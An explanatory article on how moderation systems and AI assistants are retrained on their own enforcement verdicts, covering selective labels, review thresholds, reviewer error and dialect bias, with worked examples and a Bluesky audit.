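# Training Moderation and AI Safety Models on Their Own Enforcement Decisions

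## How an enforcement decision becomes a training label

Content moderation means deciding which posts, accounts and conversations break an online service's rules, and acting on those decisions. On large services, software scores new material for signs of a violation, people review a small part of it, and the service removes, restricts or leaves up each item. The service keeps these decisions, and its engineers use them as examples to train the next version of the software. Companies that run AI assistants do something similar with conversations that break their usage rules.

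This reuse creates a loop in which today's model helps choose which posts people review, and their decisions shape tomorrow's model. Here, a *violation* is an item that breaks the written rule, whether or not anyone noticed. A *verdict* is the decision that a reviewer or system recorded about an item, and it may be wrong. An *enforcement label* is a training label that comes from a verdict, report, appeal or automated action meant to enforce the rules. A *purpose-made label* is created only for training or measurement, usually for an item picked by a known sampling rule.

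### One post, from flag to training set

Suppose someone publishes a Facebook post that insults a religious group. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether the post is hate speech, and a separate enforcement system uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it, or send it to a review team. Most posts score too low for any of these actions.

A post can also reach review by other routes. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator Facebook used to plan its review capacity. The simulator's unit is the job, which is one review task for one piece of content. The system creates a job when a user reports a post or a classifier flags it. It can also create jobs from an earlier job, for instance by opening separate jobs for the posts on a reported page. Two users who report the same post at different times create two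 jobs, so one post can receive more than one verdict.

The job then joins a queue with others of the same language, region or suspected violation. Meta ranks content for review by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. The reviewer may call the post benign, pass it to a colleague or take action against it. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes the typical outsourced moderator as judging hundreds of items a day, spending seconds on each and applying complex, frequently changing rules from memory.

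If the reviewer removes the post, its author can usually appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million decisions that users appealed inside the platforms, of which the platforms reversed 30%. Because users choose what to appeal, the 30% reversal rate doesn't estimate the error rate across all decisions. An appeal can change a stored verdict, so a training set needs the corrected version.

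Finally, the platform stores the outcome and uses it for training. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), which models the whole process mathematically, points out that a reviewer's decision both enforces policy on a post and labels it. Meta confirms that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. YouTube continuously feeds data from human reviews into most of its automated systems.

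Models now often do the reviewing. By June 2026, large language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to reach 90% or more for some kinds of violation by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Social Media Today reported from TikTok's EU figures that the company's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. When a platform stores such actions as labels, as Facebook did to train a classifier for abusive accounts, it trains one model on another model's decisions.

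### Notation

Five symbols describe the loop:

- *x* is the item: a post, an account or a conversation.
- *y\** is its true status, 1 if *x* is a violation and 0 if it is not.
- *s* is the score that the current model gives to *x*, from 0 to 1, with higher scores for likelier violations.
- *O* is 1 if a reviewer or a system examined *x* and recorded a verdict, and 0 otherwise.
- *y* is that verdict, 1 for "violation" and 0 for "no violation". Where *O* = 0 there is no *y*.

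The training data include *y* only for items where *O* = 1, but the model must predict *y\** for every item. Training therefore estimates P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *O* = 1), the probability that an examined item like *x* received a "violation" verdict. The platform needs P(*y\** = 1 | *x*), the probability that any item like *x*, examined or not, is a violation.

The two quantities match if verdicts are correct and if, among items the model can't distinguish, the examined ones are violations as often as the unexamined ones. Even then, the store must hold enough examples of each kind of item for the model to learn from. None of this is guaranteed, because the current score *s* strongly influences *O*. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for labels that exist only for cases examined because of an earlier decision.

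Lykouris and Weng model the first half of the problem: their training data at any moment include only the posts that reviewers have finished reviewing. But they assume that a reviewer always sees a post's true harm, so that *y* equals *y\**, and leave reviewer mistakes as an open question. Real platforms have both unreviewed posts and reviewer mistakes.

### Prevalence, precision and recall

*Prevalence* is the share of all items, flagged or not, that are violations. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are violations, and *recall* is the share of all violations that are flagged. The table shows all three for an invented platform with a million posts.

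| | Violations (*y\** = 1) | Not violations (*y\** = 0) | All posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,090 | 997,910 | 999,000 |
| All posts | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is 2,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.2%. Precision is 910 out of 1,000, or 91%. Recall is 910 out of 2,000, or 45.5%.

The first two rates are realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a prevalence of 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and an average enforcement precision of about 91% across Facebook's rules. (Meta measures prevalence as a share of views, so a post that many people see counts for more.) The recall is made up, which is typical of the subject because recall is hard to measure. A platform can estimate precision by rechecking its flagged posts. To estimate recall, it has to know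 about the 1,090 violations that nobody flagged, which it can only find by examining posts it had no reason to suspect.

If reviewers examine only the flagged posts, violations make up 91% of the training set but 0.2% of the traffic the model will process.

A company's reported error rate also depends on the denominator. The 90 wrong flags in the table are 9% of all flags but 0.009% of all posts. Meta has published both kinds of figure. One is the precision of 91%, and the other, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), is that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced in a quarter. The precision figure is the relevant one for training on the removals, because it implies that about one removal in eleven would enter the training set with the wrong label unless an appeal or a later check corrects it.

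Precision and recall also affect how much of the work a platform hands over to models. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), a paper from Google, proposes letting a language model take over a whole review queue only once it reaches minimum levels of precision and recall, ideally both higher than human raters achieve. But recall measured on a queue covers only the violations that entered the queue.

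### The two-threshold review queue

Large platforms commonly sort posts using two thresholds on the score. The system automatically removes posts above the upper threshold, leaves alone those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng find this pattern in two papers by engineers at Facebook and Meta. YouTube describes the upper part of it, saying that it automates decisions when confidence is high and sends the rest of what its systems flag to a human reviewer.

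The thresholds serve different purposes, and a platform may use only one of them on a given stream of posts. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) distinguishes the two uses. Posts that users have reported are already likely to be harmful, so the model filters out the clear violations and reviewers don't have to check them. For new posts in general, which are mostly harmless and too numerous for reviewers to read, the model lets reviewers skip the clearly harmless ones.

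The case for spending reviewers' time on the middle range is that a second look changes more decisions there. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the harm of individual posts varies around an average *h* for their type, which is negative when posts of that type are harmless on average. Without review, the best policy is to remove the types with *h* above zero and keep the others. A review helps only when a post's own harm is on the other side of zero from its type's average. One of their simulations has two types with the same normal spread (a standard deviation of 1), one with *h* = −1 and one with *h* = 0.1. From these figures, the expected loss that a review prevents works out to about 0.08 for the first type and 0.35 for the second, which is roughly four times as much. The argument is weaker when some types vary more than others, because a type far from the borderline but with a wide spread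 can deserve review more than a borderline type whose posts are much alike.

Sending more posts to review lengthens the wait. Makhijani and colleagues simulated transferring one queue to a group of reviewers in Texas. The share of available time those reviewers spent on jobs rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. When reviewers have so little spare time, a platform that wants a wider middle band has to hire more of them or accept that harmful posts stay up longer.

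As a result, the stored training data is full of doubtful cases. Posts below the lower threshold get a verdict only if a user reports them, and posts above the upper threshold get a human verdict only if the platform checks its own removals. Those checks may be selective too. In the case study by Makhijani and colleagues, whether a post went to validation depended on its content type, its views so far and whether its score was under a set threshold.

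Platforms also change their thresholds for reasons unrelated to training. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would require much higher confidence before taking content down, and that for less severe violations Meta would wait for someone to report a problem. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* reproduces the announcement. A change like this alters *O* immediately, and new labels for the less severe violations would then come mainly from content that users choose to report.

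### Why platforms reuse verdicts

The first reason is volume. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures for the second quarter of 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts for each reviewer. A reviewer who judges 500 posts a day for 22 days gets through 11,000, less than 0.3% of that share. At that rate, all the reviewers together would still produce about 165 million verdicts a month, far more than most research data sets contain.

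The second reason is cost, because the platform has already paid for the verdict and a purpose-made label takes additional work. Makhijani and colleagues write that one of the problems Facebook's managers have to solve is how to divide reviewers' time between labelling for training and enforcing the rules. Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed part of the workforce for labelling, because it cannot adjust to swings in the number of posts and can leave reviewers idle.

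Outside labour is cheap per task but can produce inconsistent labels. The Pulitzer Center's *Meta Trains Artificial Intelligence in Brazil Paying Less Than a Dollar* reports that people in Brazil earned about nine US cents a task labelling material on floods, violence and politics through the contractor Appen. They had little guidance and classified the material inconsistently.

Even at nine cents a post, random samples are expensive when violations are rare. In the table above, a reviewer finds a violation in about every 1.1 flagged posts, but would have to read around 917 unflagged posts to find one. The labelling cost per violation found is therefore about ten cents for flagged posts and more than 80 dollars for unflagged posts. The extra money pays for information about the violations that the flags missed, which reviewing more flagged posts cannot provide.

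Verdicts are also more current than a data set bought two years ago, because new slang, scams and conflicts show up in the review queue within days. Meta contrasts its practice of learning from millions of current pieces of content with the usual reliance on a fixed data set.

The last advantage is that new decisions reflect the current rules, because reviewers apply the policy in force at the time, including unpublished guidance. An older collection of decisions has to be updated when the policy changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that looks up similar past cases instead of retraining a model. After each policy change, moderators have to search the library for affected cases and revise the labels and rationales by hand.

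Despite these advantages, a large number of verdicts can still teach a model little. Meta says that when its reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, they saw too much content that was plainly harmless or of low severity, and many of their decisions were not very useful for improving its technology. Platforms also don't rely only on enforcement labels. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Facebook planned for reviewers to spend more time training its automated systems and measuring their quality. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment. That test would reveal little if the comparison labels came from the system's own past removals.

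### Two kinds of model that learn from verdicts

A *safety classifier* takes an item *x*, such as a piece of content, an account or a conversation, and returns a score *s* for how likely it is to be a violation. Training moves *s* towards the verdict stored as the item's label. Errors in the labels lead the classifier to flag acceptable items or miss violations.

An *assistant model* is the conversational AI whose own behaviour is being judged. Here *x* is a conversation, and the verdict is on what the model wrote in it. Training makes the assistant less likely to write the kind of reply that drew a "violation" verdict and more likely to write acceptable ones, rather than teaching it to return a score. (Reinforcement learning calls such a model the policy model, where "policy" means a way of choosing outputs, not a written rule.) If reviewers wrongly mark a careful answer about drug doses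 as a violation, a classifier that learns from the mistake will flag similar answers, and an assistant that learns from it may stop giving them.

Training a safety classifier and training an assistant are often connected, because AI companies can use the classifier to select conversations for training the assistant. The assistant then doesn't learn from the kinds of conversations the classifier fails to flag.

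### Where the loop can go wrong

There are four weak points:

- Flags and thresholds choose the cases that reviewers see, so the store may contain no examples of a violation that the current model scores low and users do not report.
- A verdict records what a reviewer or a system did with an item, given the time, context and options available, and this can differ from whether the item broke the rule.
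- Retraining can carry an error from the stored verdicts into the new model, whose flags then help to fill the next store, and over several rounds the error may grow, persist or shrink.
- Rules, reviewers and labelling tools change over the years, so an old label and a new one can share a name and mean different things.

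## Learning only from the cases that were flagged

A training set built from flagged posts leaves out the violations that the flags missed. Courts face the same problem with bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court, so the records hold outcomes only for released defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show that the labeled cases are not a random sample of all cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the problem is common wherever decisions screen people in or out.

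In moderation, flagging a post makes a label possible, as releasing a defendant does in the bail example. Unlike courts, platforms can recover the missing labels. A detained defendant has no court appearance to observe, but an unflagged post already has a true status, which a reviewer can determine by reading it.

### How this differs from ordinary missing data

If a server fault deleted a random tenth of a platform's stored verdicts, a model trained on the rest would be almost as good as one trained on all of them, because the remaining verdicts would resemble the lost ones.

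Suppose the platform reviews half of its English posts and one in twenty of its Tamil posts, choosing at random within each language. The stored data contain too few Tamil posts, but those posts are typical of Tamil posts overall. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", which means that among items with the same features *x*, the examined ones are violations as often as the unexamined ones.

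When flags choose the posts, the previous version of the model decides which labels will be missing from the next version's training data. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, write down what this does to the data. In the notation used here, the share of the training set taken up by items with features *x* and true status *y\** is proportional to

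P(*x*) × P(*y\** | *x*) × P(*O* = 1 | *x*).

The first two factors describe the traffic. The third is the chance that someone examines an item like *x*. Under a strict threshold, it equals 1 for items that score above the threshold and 0 for the rest, so the new model's training data contains none of the traffic that the old model classified as harmless.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe when selectively labelled data can still show how accurate and fair an algorithm is. Their method for recovering an exact answer requires the data to be missing at random and every kind of case to have a chance of being examined that is safely above zero. A pure score threshold meets the first requirement, because the score depends only on *x*, but fails the second.

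User reports can also break the first requirement. A user may know the history between two people or recognise a local insult, while the model has only the text. Reported posts are then worse than unreported posts with the same text. Lakkaraju and colleagues call such information "unobservables".

Without an assumption about how cases were chosen, the data support only a range of answers. On the invented platform with a million posts, reviewers confirmed 910 violations among 1,000 flagged posts. If the platform knows nothing about the other 999,000, the total number of violations could be anywhere from 910 to 999,910, so recall could be anywhere from 0.09% to 100%. Reviewing another thousand flagged posts would barely narrow that range.

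### Retraining on flagged posts when nothing else changes

Regular retraining can fail to correct a model's blind spots, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove with a very small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Most of their paper concerns populations that change their behaviour in response to a model. In this example the population stays fixed, so the failure comes entirely from the selection of labels.

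In moderation terms, suppose every post in a stream is a violation. Ten per cent are of a familiar kind (*x* = 1) and 90% are of a hidden kind (*x* = −1). The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and a maximum *B*. It gives each post the score σ(θ*x*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The familiar kind scores σ(θ) and the hidden kind scores σ(−θ), and the two scores always add to 1. Reviewers examine every post that scores at least 0.5 and never make a mistake.

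Training chooses the θ that gives the lowest average loss, where the loss on a violation is −log(score). With labels for all posts, the average loss is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ).

Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1. σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for every permitted θ, so the slope is always positive and the best choice is θ = 0. Both kinds then score 0.5, which is just enough for reviewers to see them.

But if θ starts above zero, reviewers see only posts of the familiar kind. The average loss on those posts is log(1 + e^−θ), which falls as θ rises, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum, *B*. The table shows the result when θ starts at 0.5 and *B* is 3.

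| Model | θ | Score of familiar kind | Score of hidden kind | Loss on flagged posts | Loss on all posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Retrained on flagged posts | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.75 |
| Retrained on all posts | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Retraining on flagged posts cuts the loss on flagged posts to about a tenth and triples the loss on all posts. Precision stays at 100% and recall at 10%. The model becomes much more confident that the hidden kind is harmless without seeing any examples of it. Another round of retraining produces the same result because the flagged posts are the same.

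The example is contrived, and its result depends heavily on using a single number θ for both kinds, so that raising one score must lower the other. With a separate number for each kind, retraining on flagged posts would leave the hidden kind at 0.38, which is still a miss but no worse than before. Real classifiers lie somewhere in between. Retraining can help if, for instance, a model learns a new slur from flagged posts and then recognises it in posts it used to miss. The example therefore shows only that flagged posts don't guarantee a correction, not that retraining on them always does harm.

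Kilbertus and colleagues prove a more general result about the same weakness. If a threshold rule wrongly skips a group of cases, at least one of the models that look best on the data collected under that rule is worse in reality than the best available model. This happens because performance on the collected data depends only on cases that the old rule let through. A new model that still ignores the skipped group scores the same as one that would handle it correctly, and collecting more data under the old rule would not show which is better.

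A blind spot can also arise by chance. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a decision-maker who must learn the success rate of one kind of case by accepting some of them. Once the decision-maker stops accepting cases, no more outcomes arrive and the estimate stops changing. A platform might similarly test a new category of post by reviewing ten of them, and drop the category if it finds fewer than two violations. If 30% of the posts in the category are violations, the platform will still drop it about 15% of the time, and it won't discover the mistake from later flagged posts because none will come from that category.

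When Wei gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, the best policy can stop accepting cases for good after enough disappointing results. When only the long-run average reward matters, it always keeps some chance of accepting another case.

### The overlap condition

The usual repair for an unbalanced sample is to give under-represented items more weight. In the example with two languages, suppose the platform has 10,000 posts in each. Reviewers examine 5,000 English posts and 500 Tamil ones. If each English verdict counts twice and each Tamil verdict counts 20 times, both languages again stand for 10,000 posts. The general rule, known as inverse probability weighting, is to give each examined item the weight

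*w* = 1 / P(*O* = 1 | *x*).

If reviewers examine no Tamil posts, the training set has no Tamil verdicts to weight, and the formula divides by zero. The method therefore requires P(*O* = 1 | *x*) to be above zero for every kind of item. This is the *overlap condition*, which some statisticians call positivity.

A very small chance of examination also causes problems. If reviewers see one in 10,000 posts of some kind, each verdict, including any mistaken one, has to represent 10,000 posts. Liu and colleagues therefore ask for "strict" overlap, which means the chance of examination must be above some fixed minimum.

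De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that selective labels will rarely satisfy this condition, even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. People make these decisions by predicting the same outcome the model is supposed to learn. When the prediction seems easy, they all decide the same way, and a class of cases never gets labeled. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained on released defendants has to extrapolate from other people to make predictions about them.

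Their main example is closer to moderation, because suspicion leads to an examination. A child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives more than 15,000 calls a year, and its staff decide which ones to investigate. The researchers had 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with over 800 variables for each. They could see whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, but only for the investigated cases.

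In the real data, the missing labels caused little visible harm. A model trained on investigated calls also gave fairly low risk scores to the calls that staff would almost certainly have dismissed, and there were few such calls. The researchers then altered the data. They kept the real decisions and outcomes only for calls with a more than 90% chance of investigation, and marked all the others as dismissed and harmless. This time the model did badly on the dismissed calls, but its results on the labelled calls did not show the problem. The harm from missing labels therefore depends on how different the unexamined cases are, which can't be measured from the labelled cases.

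Valdrighi and colleagues compared several corrections in a simulated lending business over 400 rounds of retraining. The lender saw repayment only for applicants who scored above a threshold, and its decisions changed applicants' credit scores. A "doubly robust" method, which combines reweighting with predictions of the missing outcomes, became very inaccurate. The researchers suggest that the threshold broke the method's assumptions. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. Their own method, which trains against the worst labels the unexamined cases could plausibly have, came closest to the results of training with every label.

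Other methods use disagreement between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's records include some outcomes that are missing from the strict judge's. Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences to evaluate models, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses them to train models. These methods help a platform less when one model selects the posts for all its reviewers, because the reviewers may disagree about the posts they see, but none of them sees the posts that the model left out.

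### Counting unflagged posts as benign

Engineers who train only on flagged posts run short of harmless examples, since most flagged posts are violations. They can add a large number of unflagged posts labeled "no violation", but this mislabels every violation that was never flagged. On the invented platform, these are only 1,090 of the 999,000 unflagged posts, or about 0.1%, yet they make up more than half of all violations. Training on them teaches the model to treat violations as acceptable.

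The effect on the model's scores follows from a short calculation. Suppose an item gets the label 1 if someone examined it and found a violation, and 0 in every other case. If the verdicts are correct and the data are missing at random, the chance that an item like *x* has the label 1 is

P(*y\** = 1 | *x*) × P(*O* = 1 | *x*).

A model trained on these labels estimates the product, so its score does not separate how likely an item is to break the rule from how likely the platform was to look at it. The product is zero for a kind of violation that nobody examines. Labelling unflagged posts benign trains the model to score that kind as low as possible, whereas leaving them out of the training set gives it no information about that kind. In the version of the Valdrighi example with a separate number for each kind, the benign labels would push the hidden kind's number as far towards zero as the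 model allowed, instead of leaving it at 0.38.

If flags caught the same share of every kind of violation, all the scores would shrink by the same factor, the ranking of posts would stay the same, and a lower threshold would solve the problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) found that the share caught differed greatly between kinds on Reddit, where volunteers moderate separate communities. The study covered 97 of the most popular communities and eight norms that almost all of them share, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry. It estimated that 6.25% of the comments that moderators left up in 2016–17 broke at least one norm (95% confidence interval 5.36% to 7.13%). For December 2020, the estimate was 4.28% (2.50% to 6.26%).

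Moderators removed 4.86% of the violating comments in the earlier period and 10.54% in the later one. In 2016–17 they removed about 35% of the comments that linked to pornography, but only 4% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. A model trained on every comment to predict removal would learn to give an unmistakable slur about one-eighth the score of an unmistakable pornographic link. Part of the gap may reflect deliberate tolerance, since some communities allow language that most others forbid. The label "not removed" covers both comments that moderators accepted and comments that they never saw.

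Park and colleagues themselves trained their classifiers on such labels, using 2.8 million removed comments and a similar number that had stayed up. The classifiers were still useful because the researchers set them to flag generously and then had people check a sample of the results. About one flagged comment in five was a violation that moderators had left in place. The researchers also read comments that the classifiers had not flagged, and about 1% of those were violations. Even that low rate matters because most comments go unflagged. In the community r/videos, where the classifiers flagged about a quarter of the comments, these rates imply that they missed roughly one violation in eight. This estimate was possible only because the researchers had checked unflagged comments.

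De-Arteaga and colleagues also recommend adding uninvestigated cases as negatives, but only under a condition that platforms seldom meet. They add a call when its estimated chance of investigation is below 5%, assuming that experts who consistently dismiss a kind of call are probably right. At the hotline, a trained worker had considered every call. On a platform, usually no person has looked at a low-scoring post, so consistently low scores for a kind of post reflect only the model's consistency, not expert agreement.

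### What a random sample found on Bluesky

Outsiders can rarely check which harmful posts a platform fails to flag, because they see neither the full stream of posts nor the moderation decisions. The social network Bluesky publishes both. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used this data to audit the labels that Bluesky's default moderation service attached to posts during 2025. The labels mark posts as, for example, pornographic, rude or threatening. Many labels hide a post or add a warning without removing it from the network, so a "miss" here means a harmful post without a label, not necessarily one that Bluesky should have deleted.

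The researchers drew two samples of 1,000 posts each. One contained posts that Bluesky had labelled, divided almost equally among nine types of harm, and the other was drawn at random from the whole public stream. Two of the researchers judged each post safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policies. They agreed on 91% of the posts, and a third researcher settled the disagreements.

In the labelled sample, 837 of the 1,000 posts were judged unsafe, a precision of about 84%. Precision ranged from 100% for pornography to 51% for rudeness. Because the sample represented each type of label equally, it understates how accurate Bluesky's labels are in ordinary use, where pornography accounts for about 70% of them. Weighting the nine results by the number of labels of each type raises the precision to about 95%. Reweighting works because every type of label had a known chance, well above zero, of entering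 the sample.

The researchers found 27 unsafe posts in the random sample. Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22%. The table divides the 27 posts by how Bluesky usually applies the relevant label. The 95% intervals are calculated with Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions in small samples.

| Type of harm | Unsafe posts | Labelled by Bluesky | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
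| Usually labelled by software | 10 | 6 | 60% | 31–83% |
| Usually labelled by people | 17 | 0 | 0% | 0–18% |
| All | 27 | 6 | 22% | 11–41% |

All six of the posts Bluesky labelled in this sample were unsafe, so someone who checked only labelled posts would have found no errors. Overall accuracy would also have been misleading, because Bluesky's decisions matched the researchers' on 979 of the 1,000 random posts, while a service that labelled nothing would have matched them on 973.

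The intervals are wide because recall is estimated from only 27 unsafe posts, which the researchers found by reading 1,000. The data are compatible with Bluesky catching anywhere from one in nine unsafe posts to two in five. Even the higher figure is below half, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Bluesky missed most of them. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would require around 270 unsafe posts, and finding that many would require reading nearly 10,000 random ones. At the invented platform's 0.2% prevalence, it would require reading more than 130,000.

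The result also depends on what the researchers considered unsafe. Opinions differ most on rudeness, intolerance and threats, and many of the labels for these were on replies, which the researchers judged without seeing the conversation. They agreed with 91% of Bluesky's labels on original posts but only 72% of those on replies. A stricter or looser reading of "rude" could change the count of 17 considerably. Posts that Bluesky took down before the researchers collected their data may also be missing, which would make recall look lower than it was.

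Singh and colleagues studied Bluesky's labels and did not train a model on them. Anyone who trained a model on the random sample, with unlabelled posts as the harmless examples, would be teaching it that 21 of the 27 unsafe posts were harmless. Those 21 include every unsafe post of the types that people usually label. The researchers say moderators missed these posts because they mostly review what users report or the system brings up, and can't read everything else.

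The researchers ran a separate test for unsafe posts that the software had missed. They took 336 labelled posts with a single image and searched 40 million posts for the unlabelled post most similar to each. They then ran the matches through Bluesky's public labelling rules, which convert scores from a commercial image classifier into labels. The rules would have flagged 47 of the 336 matches. Two annotators found that 36 of the other 289 were unsafe.

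Of those 36 posts, 22 had scores a little or moderately below the threshold for a label. Many of them would reach a reviewer, and so a training set, if Bluesky lowered the threshold or had reviewers check posts that scored in a band below it. The other 14 had high scores only in categories that none of Bluesky's rules used, such as "general suggestive", so lowering the existing thresholds would not catch them. To collect examples like these, Bluesky would have to write new rules, rely on users to report the posts, or review some posts that its rules did not flag.

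## What a moderator's verdict records

Reviewing more posts adds verdicts to the training set, but some of those verdicts are wrong. A verdict depends on three things:

- whether the item breaks the rule;
- how the reviewer understands the item and the rule;
- the circumstances of the review, such as the time available and whether the screen shows who the author is or how a model scored the item.

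The stored label is a single 1 or 0, so it mixes all three. Suppose a Wikipedia volunteer sees that someone without an account has deleted a paragraph, and a model has put a red warning dot beside the edit. The volunteer restores the paragraph within five seconds. If a well-known editor had made the same deletion and there were no dot, the volunteer might have read the paragraph and agreed that it should go. The training data would then hold opposite labels for identical edits.

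### Error rates that differ between groups

Let *g* stand for a group of items, such as posts in one dialect or edits by people without accounts. Two rates describe reviewers' mistakes about the items they examine in that group:

- *a*, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that reviewers mark as violations, P(*y* = 1 | *y\** = 0, *g*).
- *b*, the false-negative rate, is the share of violations that reviewers mark as harmless, P(*y* = 0 | *y\** = 1, *g*).

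If an item has a true chance *p* of being a violation, its chance of getting a "violation" verdict is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

A classifier trained on the verdicts learns this quantity instead of *p*. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 reviewed posts, and 2,000 posts in each group are violations. Reviewers miss 10% of the violations in both groups. They wrongly mark harmless posts as violations 2% of the time in group A and 10% of the time in group B.

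| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations marked as violations | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Harmless posts marked as violations | 160 | 800 |
| All "violation" labels | 1,960 | 2,600 |
| Share of those labels that are wrong | 8% | 31% |

If the classifier can tell the groups apart and learns the labels perfectly, a post with a true 15% chance of being a violation scores 0.15 in group A and 0.22 in group B. If the platform reviews everything that scores above 0.2, it reviews group B's posts when their true chance of being a violation exceeds 12.5%, but group A's only when it exceeds 20.5%.

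Testing the classifier against more verdicts would not reveal the problem, because reviewers mark 22% of such group B posts as violations. The platform also cannot work out *a* and *b* from the verdicts alone, because group B would receive the same 2,600 "violation" labels if reviewers were as accurate as they are with group A and 27% of group B's posts were violations. To tell the two explanations apart, the platform needs other evidence of which posts broke the rule.

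Real errors also tend to cluster. Suppose outsiders mistake a friendly word for an insult, and reviewers wrongly mark 60% of the harmless posts that contain it. The classifier gives those posts a score of about 0.6, and a platform that removes everything above 0.5 removes all of them. If reviewers had been wrong 40% of the time, it would remove none. Training can therefore correct a mistake that a minority of reviewers make, but it can also make the platform repeat a majority's mistake on every such post.

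### Dialect bias in toxicity labels

The best-documented group difference concerns African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 review, describes the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues that made the problem widely known. According to the review, they found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used data sets, and models trained on those data were up to twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). All five tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in Standard American English. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false-positive rate for the dialect as high as 46%.

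One sample of tweets may contain more abuse than another, so a higher rate of "offensive" labels does not by itself prove error. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they told raters the likely dialect of a tweet, and those raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The words were the same, so part of the difference came from how raters read them.

Raters' beliefs also affect their verdicts. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A platform that relied on such raters would wrongly remove more of what Black users write and miss more of the abuse aimed at them. The raters' race made no difference to how they rated posts in the dialect, so a racially balanced team would not have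 removed the bias in that study.

These results come from purpose-made labels, most of them by crowd workers. Professional moderators have detailed rules and more practice but only seconds per decision, so their error rates could be higher or lower. Using language models instead does not remove the bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated speakers of the dialect as more toxic.

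### Disagreement that is not error

The error model assumes that every item has a true status *y\**. For some items the written rule allows more than one reasonable answer, and a reviewer who gives the less common one has not made a mistake.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) examines Instagram comments that five paid raters had graded for cyberbullying, using a rubric with examples. The analysis covered 9,553 comments that at least three raters considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity grade (mild, moderate or severe). All five raters chose the same grade for only 4.1% of them. Krippendorff's alpha for the three grades was 0.19, where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than by chance.

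Judging how severe a comment is may be harder than judging whether it breaks a rule. Platforms use severity to rank their queues and choose penalties, so disagreement about it can affect enforcement. If three in five reviewers would call a post a violation and the platform shows it to only one, there is a 60% chance that the platform records a violation and a 40% chance that it records none. Nobody can later tell whether a reviewer who found no violation disagreed with the majority or was tired and made a mistake.

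When several ratings exist for each item, a model can learn to predict how raters would split. Bisharat and colleagues got most of the benefit by adjusting an existing model's probabilities, without retraining it. On a data set about irony, predicting the split matched both men's and women's judgements better than predicting the majority answer did. It did not narrow the gap in accuracy between the two groups, because the model gives the same prediction for both groups on each comment. The method needs several ratings per item, which enforcement queues seldom have.

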